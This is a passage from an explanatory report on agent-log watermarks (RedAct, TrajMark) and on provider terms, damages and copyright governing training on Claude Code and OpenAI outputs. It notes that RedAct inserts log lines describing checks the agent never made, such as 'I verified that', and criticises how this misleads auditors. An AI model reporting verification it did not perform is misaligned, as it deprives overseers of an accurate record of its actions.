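| A repeated check after a tool result | 16.4–18.5% | 0% |

Unlike the first two marks, the last two depend on what happens during the task. The weaker marks could still be useful, because an owner can test a model many times. If a mark appears in 18.5% of a copy's runs and the runs are independent, there is a 98% chance that it appears at least once in 20 runs.

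A single appearance of the mark wouldn't be proof, though. Even with no false alarms in 500 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, and an innocent model would then have an 11% chance of producing the mark at least once in 20 runs. An innocent company's model might also produce the mark more often than the untrained models used for comparison, because it may have learned from many other agents' logs, in which checking the environment is ordinary behaviour. *RedAct* recommends treating a watermark as statistical evidence, with a human review before any serious accusation.

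Marks can also make a log less accurate. *RedAct* adds its marks after the run, and some describe checks the agent never made. An auditor who reads "I verified that" in a log might believe the agent had checked something. *RedAct* keeps the final answer unchanged, but an auditor also needs an accurate record of the steps. *TrajMark* (2026), a later watermark for coding agents, adds seals meant to reveal which part of a trajectory someone has altered.

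Both methods suit dataset publishers better than they suit Anthropic or OpenAI. A publisher controls the prompts and can add a secret sentence to them. A provider's customers write their own prompts, so the provider would have to use phrases already in those prompts or add some, and the agent would have to take an extra step in the marked runs. At the earlier estimate of 2.3 cents per exchange, one extra step in 5% of runs would add about a tenth of a cent to the average run. But customers might reasonably ask why their agent was doing things they hadn't requested.

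The provider would also need access to the suspected model. It could query a student that a company sells through an API, but a firm that uses its student only in-house doesn't have to let outsiders query it.

### Who owns the outputs and who may train on them

Programmers with identical Claude Code logs may have different rights, because the terms that govern a log depend on the plan. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to the Pro and Max plans and its commercial terms to the Team and Enterprise plans and the API.

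Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) both give the customer whatever rights Anthropic has in the outputs. So do OpenAI's business agreement and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which covers individuals. Each company then restricts training:

| Customer | Restriction on the customer | May the provider train on the customer's content? |
|---|---|---|
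| Anthropic, business | May not access the service to build a competing product, including to train competing models | No, unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic, individual | May not use the service to develop competing products, including to develop or train AI models | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| OpenAI, business | May not use outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions | No, unless the customer agrees |
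| OpenAI, individual | May not use outputs to develop competing models, or extract outputs automatically | Yes, unless the user opts out |

Even after an individual user opts out, Anthropic may train on conversations that the user has rated or that Anthropic has flagged for safety review.

Google's terms for the Gemini API were similar in 2025. Google claimed no ownership of what the model generated but barred customers from using the service to develop competing models.

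Small differences in the wording of a provider's terms could greatly affect whether a firm may train on old logs. OpenAI restricts what a customer does with outputs, so the restriction covers a firm that decides to train on its logs a year later. Anthropic's business terms restrict accessing the service in order to train a competing model. A firm that used Claude Code only to fix bugs, and later thought of training a student model, could argue that it never accessed the service for that purpose. Anthropic might reply that the terms also forbid customers to "duplicate the Services", and it isn't clear who would win.

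Both companies' restrictions also depend on what counts as competing. Anthropic's rule covers any competing product, not just models. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* let customers train models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they didn't distribute them. This exception suggests that OpenAI thought in-house models could compete. A general coding agent that replaces Codex inside a company may therefore break OpenAI's rule even if the company never sells it.

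The same version let customers get a cheaper model by fine-tuning OpenAI's own models on outputs, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* make a similar exception for its fine-tuning services. A customer who does this depends on the provider to offer a suitable small model and to keep running it.

### What a provider could enforce

The simplest penalty is to suspend the account, which both companies may do if a customer breaks the rules. Suspension would hurt a firm that still relies on the stronger agent for hard tasks, but not one that no longer needs it.

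Anthropic may recover little in damages from a business customer. Its commercial terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a firm had spent only the $22,900 on Opus tokens from the earlier example, Anthropic could recover at most that amount under the contract. The cap applies only as far as the law allows, and a court might refuse to apply it to a customer who used false identities. Anthropic could also ask a court to order the firm to stop.

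OpenAI can claim more under its agreement, which lets it seek lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions and doesn't cap damages for wilful misconduct. Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for losses from a breach without stating any limit, so on paper a programmer on a personal plan could owe Anthropic more than a company would for copying on a much larger scale.

No published court decision appears to settle whether a provider can enforce a ban on training against a customer who owns the outputs. Both companies send most disputes to private arbitration, so a case could end without giving other customers any guidance.

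A provider's position is weaker still against someone who never accepted its terms, because a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. A researcher who downloads public Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat may never have had an Anthropic account, and SenseTime bought its transcripts from data vendors. Even a buyer with its own OpenAI account could argue that the restriction doesn't apply, because under OpenAI's agreement, responses generated for other users are not the customer's "Output".

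Copyright gives the agent's provider little protection. Terms.Law (2024), a legal website that has since updated its page, cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a US appeals court denied copyright to a work with no human author. An agent's log is a less clear case, because people wrote the prompts and often much of the project's code. But those parts normally belong to the programmer, the employer or the project's contributors, not to the provider. Those owners may have a claim against someone who trains on the log without permission.

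The provider may have a stronger claim against whoever passed the log on. Anthropic forbids business customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model, so a customer who sells logs for that purpose breaks the terms even if the buyer doesn't. A buyer who persuaded the customer to sell might also face a claim for inducing the breach. A programmer who publishes a session for research, without knowing who will use it, is much less likely to have supported anyone's attempt to compete.
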